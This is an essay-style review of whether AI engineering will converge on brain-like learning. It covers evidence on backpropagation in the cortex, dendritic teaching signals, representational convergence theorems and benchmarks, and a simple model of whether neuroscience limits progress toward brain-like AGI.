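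Under a simple Hebbian rule, synapses would have strengthened most at a steady 50. But the researchers imposed the activity, so the experiment shows that synapses could learn from such changes but doesn't show that the changes carry useful error signals in a living brain.

### Errors in dendrites

Other theories separate errors from ordinary signals by location. The large pyramidal neurons of the cortex receive most of their sensory signals near the cell body and much of their feedback on distant dendrites near the brain's surface. If local inhibition cancels the feedback that the neuron's current activity already accounts for, the feedback left in the distant dendrites is an error that can guide changes at the synapses near the cell body without a separate backward phase.

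The cancellation has to be very accurate. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated models of this kind to imitate a randomly generated network with the same number of areas. Both performed poorly once errors had to cross more than two areas, and in at least one the cause was imperfect inhibition. Their own model, which uses separate neurons for errors, did about as well as backpropagation at every size they tried, up to five areas.

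Their comparison does not resolve two of the old objections, because they set the feedback weights to noisy copies of the forward weights and allowed the error neurons to have negative outputs. They justified the copied weights on the grounds that a known learning rule could produce them. Learning also broke down when the error neurons' responses varied slightly, though it survived large variations in the other neurons. Researchers could test for this difference by injecting the same noise into the layers of cortex thought to contain each kind of neuron and seeing which disrupts learning more.

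The theories are still changing quickly. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback controls bursts of firing by changing the balance of excitation and inhibition in dendrites, and reports that this mechanism is enough to learn complex image recognition.

### Teaching signals in living mice

Neuron-specific errors are hard to look for in an animal because nobody knows how a given neuron should change to improve the animal's behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) got around this by deciding for themselves how particular neurons would affect a task. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex to control a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded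 angle, and activity in the other turned it away. Six mice learned the task.

The researchers compared activity in each neuron's distant dendrites with activity near its cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons responded more strongly than usual for that level of cell-body activity, and those of the unhelpful neurons responded less strongly. When the pattern was moving away, the relationship reversed. All six mice showed this. A single broadcast error would have pushed both groups the same way, whereas backpropagation sends them opposite signals, like the 1 and −1 in the small network.

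When the team activated inhibitory neurons that target the dendrites, the signals disappeared and learning worsened. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the findings were the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

The experiment is good evidence against the view that the cortex learns only from broadcast signals. It is much weaker evidence for backpropagation, because every theory of dendritic errors predicts neuron-specific signals. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking rather than its size, unlike those in standard backpropagation. The inhibition also reduced the neurons' overall activity, so losing the teaching signal may not be the only reason learning suffered. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the dendritic activity changes synapses or just helps with the task from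 moment to moment.

*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) reports a result with the same ambiguity in a more natural task. The researchers trained mice to lick one of two spouts and then moved the spouts. Some dendrites became strongly active when a mouse missed and then corrected itself, but not when it missed and gave up. Most of this activity came after the correction had begun, so it probably didn't cause the correction and may have helped the mouse learn instead. They did not test this by interfering with the activity.

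### Settling first, learning second

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the movement of neural activity before the synapses change is central to learning. They propose a process called prospective configuration, in which neurons first settle into the activity that would produce the right outcome, and the synapses then change to make that activity permanent. Most related work treats any such movement as a flaw that makes the approximation to backpropagation worse.

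Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight to both expectations, all weights and activities are 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. Backpropagation weakens the shared connection from the sight to the hidden neuron. The expected sound falls from 1 to 0.64, as it should, but the expected smell also falls, to 0.8, although it was correct.

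In a predictive coding network with the outcomes fixed at 0 and 1, the hidden neuron settles at 0.67. That would make the smell too weak, so the smell neuron has a positive error, and its connection gets stronger to compensate. After the update, the sound is at 0.85 and the smell is at 0.97. The unwanted change in the smell is about a sixth of the change in the sound, compared with more than half under backpropagation.

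Song and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations. Networks that settled before updating their weights learned better when they had few examples or had to update after each one. They also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing categories. The largest image test, however, used small photographs in ten categories, a much smaller task than ImageNet.

They also reanalysed experiments on people. In one, people moved a stick to a target while something pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. The experimenters then paired the red background with the push that had gone with blue, and this changed how people later moved when the background was blue. Backpropagation in a simple network can't reproduce that change, because the neuron representing the blue context is silent while the background is red,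 and a connection from a silent neuron doesn't change. In prospective configuration, the familiar push reactivates the neuron, so its connections do change. More abstract models, in which people use the push to work out which context they are in, had already explained the finding, so it isn't decisive.

Other data support the same conclusion. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues compared backpropagation with a related theory in which neurons learn to need less feedback to reach a desired pattern of activity. Recordings from the mouse visual cortex fitted the related theory better.

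### Does the exact rule matter?

*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* argues that if learning succeeds, the brain's parameters must by definition have changed in a direction that reduces error. This is true, but it doesn't follow that every good learner follows the gradient closely, or that it hardly matters how the brain computes it. A small change reduces error if it points anywhere within 90 degrees of the direction of steepest descent, and a rule that points 85 degrees away will learn very slowly. If premise 2 requires only this much similarity, every successful learner meets it, and the match is not evidence of convergence.

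There is some evidence that quite different mechanisms can learn about as well as backpropagation. The ImageNet result supports this for a rule that stays close to the gradient. In simulations by Max and colleagues, some networks learned well even though their weight changes differed in direction from backpropagation's by as much as 90 degrees. But those networks were small, and a poor rule may still work on small tasks.

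On the other reading, the brain uses a different learning rule, and the difference explains why animals learn from few examples and keep what they already know. Song and colleagues make a reasonable case that a rule can have these effects, but that doesn't establish that the brain's advantage comes from its rule. Elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting in networks trained by backpropagation, and language models trained the same way can learn a new task from a few examples in their input without changing any weights. Brains may likewise owe much of their efficiency to their architecture, memory systems or prior learning. If the rule is responsible, engineers are still missing part of the brain's algorithm, which is why some forecasts of brain-like AGI depend on this question.

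The two readings are also less opposed than they look. According to Song and colleagues, a predictive coding network follows backpropagation if its synapses change at the very start of settling, and prospective configuration if they change only after it has settled. Researchers need to measure how far an outcome moves neural activity before the synapses change.

Researchers could adapt the coloured-background task to mice. They would find neurons that respond to the blue context, then present the red context with the push paired with blue. If the brain uses something like standard backpropagation, the blue neurons should stay quiet and their outgoing synapses should not change. If it uses prospective configuration, the push should activate them, and silencing them at that moment should prevent the mouse from learning anything about blue. The mouse might instead recall the blue context and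 then learn from that memory by standard backpropagation, so the researchers would also have to check whether the settled activity matches what the same cue evokes after learning.

Researchers could test whether settling explains the brain's efficiency by blocking it throughout training while leaving the dendritic error signals intact. If mice then needed many more trials, or lost associations they had already learned, that would be strong evidence that the brain's advantage lies in its learning rule.

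## Why different searches might reach the same solution

Premise 3 of the five-step argument is that hard problems have few good solutions, so separate searches tend to reach the same ones. Evolution has many examples. Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) separately evolved camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Physics allows only a few ways to form a sharp image, and this layout is a very good one. But optics doesn't determine the wiring, which differs between the two eyes. An octopus's nerve fibres leave from the back of the sheet, while a vertebrate's run across the front and exit through a hole, which causes a blind spot.

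Engineers and evolution solved the problem of moving over land differently. Engineers use wheels, but no animal moves on a wheel and axle. A wheel has to turn freely, so blood vessels and nerves couldn't cross the joint to supply living tissue, and wheels are not much use without fairly flat ground. Premise 3 is plausible for intelligence only if building a mind is more like forming an image than like moving over land.

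### What the 2026 theorems prove

The idea behind premise 3 is what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are. A network that only has to separate day from night could use average brightness, the colour of the sky or the presence of street lights, but few such shortcuts would work for recognising a thousand kinds of object from any angle. Cao and Yamins used "hard" and "alike" informally. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi defined both terms formally and proved theorems about them, with ChatGPT supplying some of the key steps.

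The theorems compare two trained networks, A and B, at two levels of strictness. The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if one fixed linear formula turns A's activity into B's for every input, so a single unit in B may be a mixture of many units in A. They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A corresponds to its own unit in B, with the same activity up to a constant factor. "Activity" here means a unit's total input before it applies its nonlinearity, such as the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

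Weak alignment doesn't normally guarantee strong alignment. Suppose A has two units with totals p and q, and B has two units with totals p + q and p − q. Either pair can be calculated from the other, yet no unit in A matches a unit in B. The nonlinearity then exposes the difference:

| Totals in A (p, q) | A after the nonlinearity | Totals in B (p + q, p − q) | B after the nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
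| −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |

A now gives the same output for both inputs, while B gives different ones. No formula can turn A's outputs into B's, so weak alignment fails there if B's next layer uses the second unit. So two networks can be weakly aligned on both sides of a nonlinearity only if the units the next layer uses already match one to one.

A unit is "used" if its total is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure how hard a task is by m, the smallest number of used units that a layer needs for a given accuracy. If A's layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must have partners in B. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 per cent of the units have partners in B.

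This result assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers. A further theorem, called zippering, assumes it only at the last layer. Each total in the last layer is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and each of those outputs bends where its unit switches on. If A and B agree at the last layer, they compute the same function from two sets of bends. In a minimal network, where no unit duplicates or cancels another, the two sets must coincide, apart from exceptional combinations of weights. The units in the second-last layer therefore match too. Their totals are also weighted sums, so the same argument applies layer by layer back towards the input.

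Real networks agree only approximately, and errors can grow on the way back. Let e be the mismatch at the last layer, L the most that one step back can multiply it, and θ the accuracy required of a match. If every layer has the same L and d, then k layers back

share of units matched ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

With e = 0.1, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and d = 100, the guarantee is 96 per cent one layer back, 84 per cent two layers back and 36 per cent three layers back, and there is no guarantee four layers back. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated L for any real design, so nobody knows how far the guarantee extends in a deep network.

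Zippering has some experimental support. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* reported that image networks with different random starting weights come close to weak alignment before each nonlinearity, move apart after it, and come back together at the next layer.

### Do brains and large models meet the conditions?

Minimality is the most doubtful condition. Many neurons in the cortex respond almost identically to others, which helps a brain average out noise and survive damage. Engineers can often delete many of a large model's weights with little loss in performance. Yamins and Nayebi reply that spare weights don't imply spare units, and that models keep improving with size, which suggests the models use the extra units. They speculate that brains evolved to be minimal because this saves energy. Experimenters could test whether a model is minimal by narrowing a layer or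 removing units until performance falls.

Predicting text of every kind and staying alive as an animal are probably both hard enough in the everyday sense. But nobody has measured m for either task, and m depends on the design of the network, so a task that is hard for one design may be easy for another. Zippering also requires the two systems to match at a last layer. A brain has no layer that outputs a probability for every word or one of a thousand category labels, so it's unclear where zippering would start.

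The main theorems cover only two nonlinearities: ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a smoothed version of it. Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results for other nonlinearities that large models use. The theorems apply less directly to biological neurons, because a single neuron can be as complicated as a network of several layers.

The networks also need comparable layers, though not equally many. Large models meet this condition fairly well, since language models of different depths tend to have similar representations at the same relative depth. In a transformer, however, each layer adds its result to a running total, and Yamins and Nayebi can prove only weak alignment for that total. Units with counterparts in another network should exist inside the attention and feedforward parts. The cortex has a rough order of areas, but it also has shortcuts and a great deal of feedback,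 which the main theorems don't cover.

The freak combinations of weights have zero probability only if training is equally likely to produce any combination, and it isn't. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for training to favour the freak combinations, but they leave the question open.

The theorems give good reason to expect two networks of the same general design to converge when trained on the same hard task. Yamins and Nayebi think that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, but that claim goes well beyond what anyone has tested. The theorems also don't cover all of premise 3, because they compare solutions within a given design, whereas engineers have to search through designs too.

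### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Contravariance is about two solutions to the same task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more boldly that networks trained on different tasks, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because the hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as different shadows of one world.

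Part of their case is mathematical. Some contrastive networks learn to make the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

ln [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If beaches and gulls occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the value is ln 4, or about 1.39, whether the network learned from pictures or from words. The proof requires every event to correspond to exactly one picture and one sentence. Real data don't meet this condition, since many sentences fit one photograph, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

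Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones differed in many ways. To compare vision models with language models, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the structure still unexplained.

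Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size can inflate the similarity measured in such comparisons. On several measures, layers with more units score as more alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to pick from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times, recorded how high unrelated data could score, and counted only similarity above that level. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centred kernel alignment, but stayed at about 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They named this weaker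 hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours are only vaguely similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, so a vision model could find cars at the same angle and a language model could find captions about the same make. The agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on enlarged collections, so the measure hadn't simply stopped working. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language held steady. These results suggest that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Koepke and colleagues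 would expect the shared categories from overlapping internet data. Among the 55 language models they tested, the newest no longer became more like a vision model as their reasoning improved.

These critiques weaken premise 3 less than they weaken the Platonic hypothesis, because a brain area for vision and a vision model both work from images, and networks with the same kind of input do converge well. But a shared world isn't enough for convergence. The kind of input also matters, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the training procedure and objective determine which tests of similarity two separately trained models reliably pass.

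### More than 600 models and four brains

The largest comparison with brains is *Alignment between Brains and AI*, which Guobin Shen and colleagues released in July 2025. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with functional MRI scans of four people. Similarity to the brain correlated with performance at 0.89 for the language models and 0.53 for the vision models. Shen and colleagues consider this compelling evidence of convergent evolution.

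The figure of 0.89 concerns the brain's response to photographs, not its handling of language. The four people looked at photographs, and each language model received a short caption of each one. A high score therefore means that a model's responses to the captions vary somewhat as a viewer's brain activity does. Each model's score was averaged over only the best-matching 5 per cent of brain regions.

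A correlation of this kind can be strong even when the resemblance is weak. If three models have accuracies of 50, 60 and 70 per cent and brain scores of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, the correlation is a perfect 1, although none of them is much like a brain. The correlation can also obscure a reversal among the best models, such as the decline that Linsley and colleagues found in vision. The vision models' correlation of 0.53 means that accuracy accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation in their brain scores.

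These 630 models are not separate searches, either. Biologists who compare species correct for common ancestry, because a dozen related finches may share a beak that evolved only once. The language models come largely from a few families, such as Llama and Qwen, and some are further-trained versions of others. All the vision models came from one software library. When Shen and colleagues grouped the models by their patterns of similarity to the brain, the groups mostly followed architecture, as expected if ancestry matters.

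Some third property may also raise both performance and similarity to the brain. Yu and colleagues propose local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a representation varies around a typical point. A curved wire takes up three-dimensional space, but an ant on it can only go forwards or backwards, so the wire's local dimension is 1. Vision models with a lower local dimension classified images better, resembled each other more and predicted brain activity better. Yu and colleagues see low local dimension as a description of what networks and brains converge on, but simpler representations may just be easier to match with almost anything. Their data are also correlational, so it isn't possible to tell from them which explanation is right.

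Shen and colleagues found that their vision models reached about 85 per cent of their final similarity to the brain a fifth of the way through training, while accuracy rose more slowly. They suggest that models may need brain-like representations before they can perform well. That is possible, but networks learn simple features such as edges early, and brains have those features too, so similarity would rise first whether or not the later improvement depended on it.

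### Shared data, shared designs and loose measures

A model can also resemble the brain because people produced its training data, even if good solutions are not rare. People photograph what interests them, usually from eye level, and write about the world in categories that their brains supply. A language model trained on human writing is learning from the output of human brains, so some resemblance is unsurprising. The DINOv3 results in vision fit this explanation, since networks trained on satellite or microscope images ended up less brain-like than those trained on everyday photographs.

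For forecasting, it may not matter much whether networks develop brain-like representations because of human data or because good solutions are scarce, since engineers have plenty of human data. But human data can have this effect only where they contain information about the brain's solution. Text and photographs reveal a lot about human categories but very little about how synapses change.

The models may also resemble each other because their builders make similar choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like reasoning, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also mention the "hardware lottery", in which ideas succeed partly because they suit the available chips. If most laboratories build transformers for similar chips, agreement among their models is weak evidence of how many other designs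 would have worked.

Loose measures make the remaining similarity look more specific than it is. Höfling and colleagues point out that there are many more ways to match a brain poorly than to match it well, so very different systems can get middling scores. In their tests, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores across the visual cortex, but its encoding score was about the same for V1 and higher areas. A good model of V1 shouldn't match higher areas equally well, because features become more complex from one area to the next. Höfling and colleagues suspect that middling scores mostly reflect general-purpose features that any system would learn from natural scenes and could then use in its own way.

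### Limits that brains face and computers do not

Brains and machines work under different physical limits, which is the main reason to expect them to reach different solutions. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large training run uses thousands of chips that each draw hundreds of watts. A brain's wiring has to fit inside a skull, which favours short connections. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times per second, whereas a chip goes through more than a billion cycles per second. Convolutional networks also rely on copying weights exactly from one place to another, which a computer can do but no known synapse can.

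These differences affect which designs work best. A transformer gains a lot from processing every word at once on a chip, but a listener hears one word at a time and would gain little from this. Grid cells are the clearest example, because in Dorrell and Whittington's analysis they are the best code only if neurons are scarce. An engineer and evolution could therefore each find the best solution under their own constraints and still arrive at different designs.

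Cannell would answer that engineers pay for energy too, so pressure for efficiency will drive their machines towards the brain's designs. Running large models is expensive, but the same pressure on different materials can produce different designs, as it did with legs and wheels. The theorems also require both networks to be minimal. If brains are minimal because they must save energy, artificial networks have been under less pressure to become minimal, so the theorems may not apply to them.

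### From representations to learning algorithms

The theorems compare two finished networks, and the proofs don't depend on how their weights were set. So even if every condition held, the theorems would not show that engineers will find the brain's learning algorithm. Backpropagation, a lucky guess and a quite different learning rule in the cortex would all lead to the same units if each reached a minimal solution to the same hard task. A match between representations therefore reveals less about learning the more widely the theorems apply.

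They are more useful for inference, the steps from input to output in a network that has already learned. If the layers match in order, the two networks pass through the same intermediate results, which is a large part of sharing an algorithm. But brain-like AGI, as defined here, has to resemble the brain in both inference and learning.

One could try to extend contravariance to learning by treating learning as the hard task. The task might be to learn many skills from little experience, using little energy, without losing the old ones. Perhaps very few learning rules could do that, in which case engineers who set themselves the same problem might well find the brain's rule. Nobody has proved that so few rules would work, and the evidence about the brain's rule is still unsettled. Engineers have also mostly worked on an easier version of the problem. They train language models on far more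 text than any child hears, so a rule that needs an enormous number of examples has been good enough.

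## Whether neuroscience limits the pace of building brain-like AGI

Premise 4 of the five-step argument is that engineers will find the missing pieces of brain-like AGI on their own, as they found attention and distributional reinforcement learning. The conclusion is that neuroscience does not limit the pace of building brain-like AGI. A simple model shows when that conclusion follows.

### A model of the bottleneck

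Suppose that brain-like AGI still needs several discoveries, that engineers and neuroscientists are both looking for each one, and that whoever gets there first publishes it. If engineering would take E years to find a piece and neuroscience would take N years, the piece arrives after the smaller of the two. Brain-like AGI needs every piece, so the slowest one sets the date:

years until brain-like AGI = the largest min(E, N) among the pieces

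The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate how the model works:

| Missing piece | Engineering alone (years) | Neuroscience alone (years) | Piece arrives after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that continues during use | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Predicting any part of the input from any other | 6 | 25 | 6 |
| Learning from few examples | 8 | 20 | 8 |

Brain-like AGI arrives after 8 years. If neuroscience became twice as fast, neuroscientists would find the three pieces in 7.5, 12.5 and 10 years, but engineers would still find each one first, so the arrival date would not change. Neuroscience would have to become more than 2.5 times as fast to bring that date forward.

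If there were also a fourth piece that engineers would never find and neuroscientists would find after 30 years, the date would move from 8 years to 30. Doubling the speed of neuroscience would then bring the date forward by 15 years, while doubling the speed of engineering would not change it. A single piece that engineers can't find is enough to make neuroscience the bottleneck again, however quickly engineers find the others.

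The number of missing pieces therefore matters a great deal. If each piece independently had a 95 per cent chance (another invented figure) of being within engineering's reach, the chance that all of them were would be 86 per cent for three pieces and 36 per cent for twenty.

Neuroscience can also bring the date forward by shortening the engineers' own search. If a discovery about the hippocampus helped engineers work out learning from few examples in 5 years instead of 8, brain-like AGI would arrive after 6 years, even though engineers still found all three pieces. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou expects roughly this kind of help. He says in *Inspired, but not mimicking* that turning findings about the brain into algorithms is often very difficult and the return is often marginal, but that neuroscience can suggest what to attempt.

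### How much of the cortex engineers have already found

Cannell believes few new ideas are needed to build brain-like AGI. He regards the cortex as a general-purpose learning machine and nearly everything in an adult mind as learned. Part of his evidence is an experiment in which researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the area of cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed edge detectors like those in V1, and the animals could see with it, though not as well as with a normal visual cortex. If one algorithm can learn to process both sight and sound, and deep learning is already close to it, then engineers mostly need bigger networks. In 2015, Cannell wrote that AGI might arrive at about the time engineers could train networks with as much computing power as a brain. On this view, the times in the engineering column are short, and when AGI arrives depends mainly on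 hardware, which the table leaves out.

Beren Millidge, who helped extend the link between predictive coding and backpropagation, has similarly claimed that machine learning models have basically cracked many of the cortex's secrets. This goes further than the evidence. The ferret experiment supports the idea that the cortex has a general algorithm but doesn't identify it. Networks and brains may also share features because both learn from the same world. Nobody has established that the cortex assigns credit the way deep learning does.

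Byrnes agrees that the cortex runs something like one general learning algorithm, but he thinks engineers have yet to find it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls this algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and argues that language models lack it. He notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex's six layers. A correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could do what people do, but the existing simulations are toys. He guesses that brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He expects that once such a design does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

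His reasoning about bottlenecks resembles the model. Something has to limit the pace, and it can't be an ingredient that is easy to supply. He thinks it is the work of researchers who try out new learning algorithms on small problems and publish the results. He also describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers, where engineers who get stuck could look up details once somebody understands the brain's method in outline. If so, *further* neuroscience would hardly matter in the last stage. But the overhang doesn't support premise 4 when it comes to finding the outline, which neither field has done after decades of work.

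One objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now if it existed. He replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that an idea can be elegant in hindsight and still take a long time to find. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. His general point still holds, but the example now also shows that AI can help solve a problem that people had failed to solve for more than a century. A correct proof is easier to recognise than a correct theory of the cortex, so AI may not speed up the search for the brain's algorithm as much.

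### The dispute over continual learning

Byrnes's main example of what language models lack is continual learning, which means changing the weights to absorb new ideas during use. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he proposes a thought experiment in which engineers remove all linear algebra from a language model's training text, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks to consult and ask it to build on them.

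Byrnes predicts that the model would fail because its weights no longer change. Each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of the textbooks again in only as many steps as it has layers. It has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and the whole chain of ideas is too long for that number of steps. A human student would spend weeks on the early chapters until they seemed obvious, and could then understand the later ones.

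Byrnes's critics answer that a model can write notes to itself. The notes carry results from its last layers back to its first, and training could teach it to write notes it can understand quickly. Byrnes thinks these notes are just more textbook material. Nobody has run the experiment, which would be expensive but would test a clear prediction.

Researchers at the company Sakana have tried another approach, training a network to turn a document directly into a small update to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports divided forecasts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* took a middle position, predicting that written notes and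 better use of long texts would become quite useful substitutes over 2026 and 2027.

Some of Byrnes's claims about the limits of language models already look dated. He wrote in early 2026 that mathematicians agreed the models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks, but AI has since solved several famous open problems. New evidence is needed to determine whether those solutions introduced new concepts or combined old ones.

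His test for AGI is to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. That is far harder than any standard benchmark, but AI has improved quickly on smaller projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance jobs and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

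### Innate wiring and training signals

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that much animal behaviour is innate. Colts walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Evolution favours these innate abilities because an animal that is nearly competent at birth is more likely to survive its first month than one that has to learn. Zador therefore thinks engineers should look for the rules by which genes wire a brain.

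Those rules have to be compact. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to. A complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Byrnes uses the same limit to argue that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple. But the genome can hold hundreds of megabytes, which is enough for a simple core and a great many special rules.

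Zador concluded that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. In 2019 he could support this by noting that neural networks were far behind a four-year-old in language and reasoning. That argument no longer holds, because language models now write large programs and prove theorems, and their design takes little from the brain. But success in mathematics is poor evidence about physical skills, such as building a nest or loading a dishwasher.

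He also suggests a way for engineers to obtain innate structure without neuroscience. An artificial network starts with almost nothing, he says, so training does what both evolution and learning do for an animal. A trained network that engineers then adapt to new tasks is in some ways like a newborn animal with useful wiring. If this comparison holds, engineers can find innate structure by brute force, though this requires enormous amounts of data.

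Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks the neglected piece is the brain's training signals. In an essay for Asterisk, he writes that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have explored few of the possible training goals. Engineers like simple goals, such as predicting the next word. He suspects evolution gave the brain a large set of specific goals, which teach different areas different things at different ages.

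He has some evidence for this. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where innate signals would come from, rather than the cortex. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches its memory of its tutor's song, and these error signals fade when it sings to a mate. These are good reasons to think that brains have many training signals, but they don't show that the signals explain why animals learn so efficiently.

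Marblestone told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that his neuroscience would hardly matter if AI transformed the world within a few years, but he guesses it will take closer to ten. To be ready by then, he wants neuroscientists to map the wiring of a whole mouse brain, of the human regions that produce innate signals, and of several other mammals' brains. He estimates that real progress would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. In the model, this work is meant to shorten the times in the neuroscience column.

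Buonomano doubts that wiring maps are worth so much. In The Transmitter, he notes that researchers can inspect every connection in ChatGPT and still have no deep understanding of how it works. Marblestone answers that researchers could use a map to rule out theories about the learning algorithm even if it doesn't explain what every circuit has learned. For instance, they could check whether auditory and visual areas have the same wiring.

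### Doing without the brain, or checking against it

Buonomano expects AI and neuroscience to keep diverging because digital computers can easily perform many operations that are hard for neurons. Engineers have returned to networks that carry information forward in time, such as Mamba, but these are not realistic models of neural circuits either. If he is right, premise 4 is false, because engineers will not have found the missing pieces of *brain-like* AGI.

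Gershman recommends looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that suggests the algorithm is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. Such evidence is most useful when ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish between two methods.

One of his examples is the randomness of neural activity. Engineers already knew several uses for randomness, such as escaping from poor solutions and exploring new actions, and neuroscientists have tested whether the brain uses it in the same ways. Here neuroscience filters ideas that come from engineers. This filtering isn't necessary, but it could shorten the search, and step 5 also requires showing that it wouldn't. The filter works only if neuroscientists would notice when the brain does something else.

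### What the record of matches leaves out

People notice when a machine learning method resembles the brain, but few researchers would publish a paper showing that a successful method resembles nothing in the brain. Suppose engineers have produced 1,000 useful methods, theorists compare each with 10 brain circuits, and one comparison in a thousand matches by chance. That would give 10 coincidences. These numbers are invented, but researchers have already proposed the cerebellum, the hippocampus, the cortex and networks of astrocytes as places where the brain might implement attention. There is much less reason to suspect coincidence in the case of distributional reinforcement learning, because it led to specific predictions about dopamine neurons that could have failed.

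Engineering also influences what neuroscientists look for in the brain. When Patel suggested this to Marblestone, he agreed that the best computational theories of the brain seem to have come largely from AI. For example, a recent model describes the cortex's layers as a system for self-supervised learning. In a University of Oxford announcement, one of its creators says the cortex "may be purpose-built" for the kind of learning behind today's most advanced AI. The model makes testable predictions, but nobody would have proposed it in those terms before engineers made self-supervised learning famous.

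The neuroscientist György Buzsáki objects to this whole approach. He thinks the concepts of psychology and AI are inventions, and that researchers should start from the brain and develop a new vocabulary for what they find there. Marblestone would fund both approaches but expects the borrowed vocabulary to work reasonably well, since image networks predict visual responses better than the alternatives neuroscientists devised. This is a sensible reply, but it shows only that AI's concepts work better than the existing alternatives.

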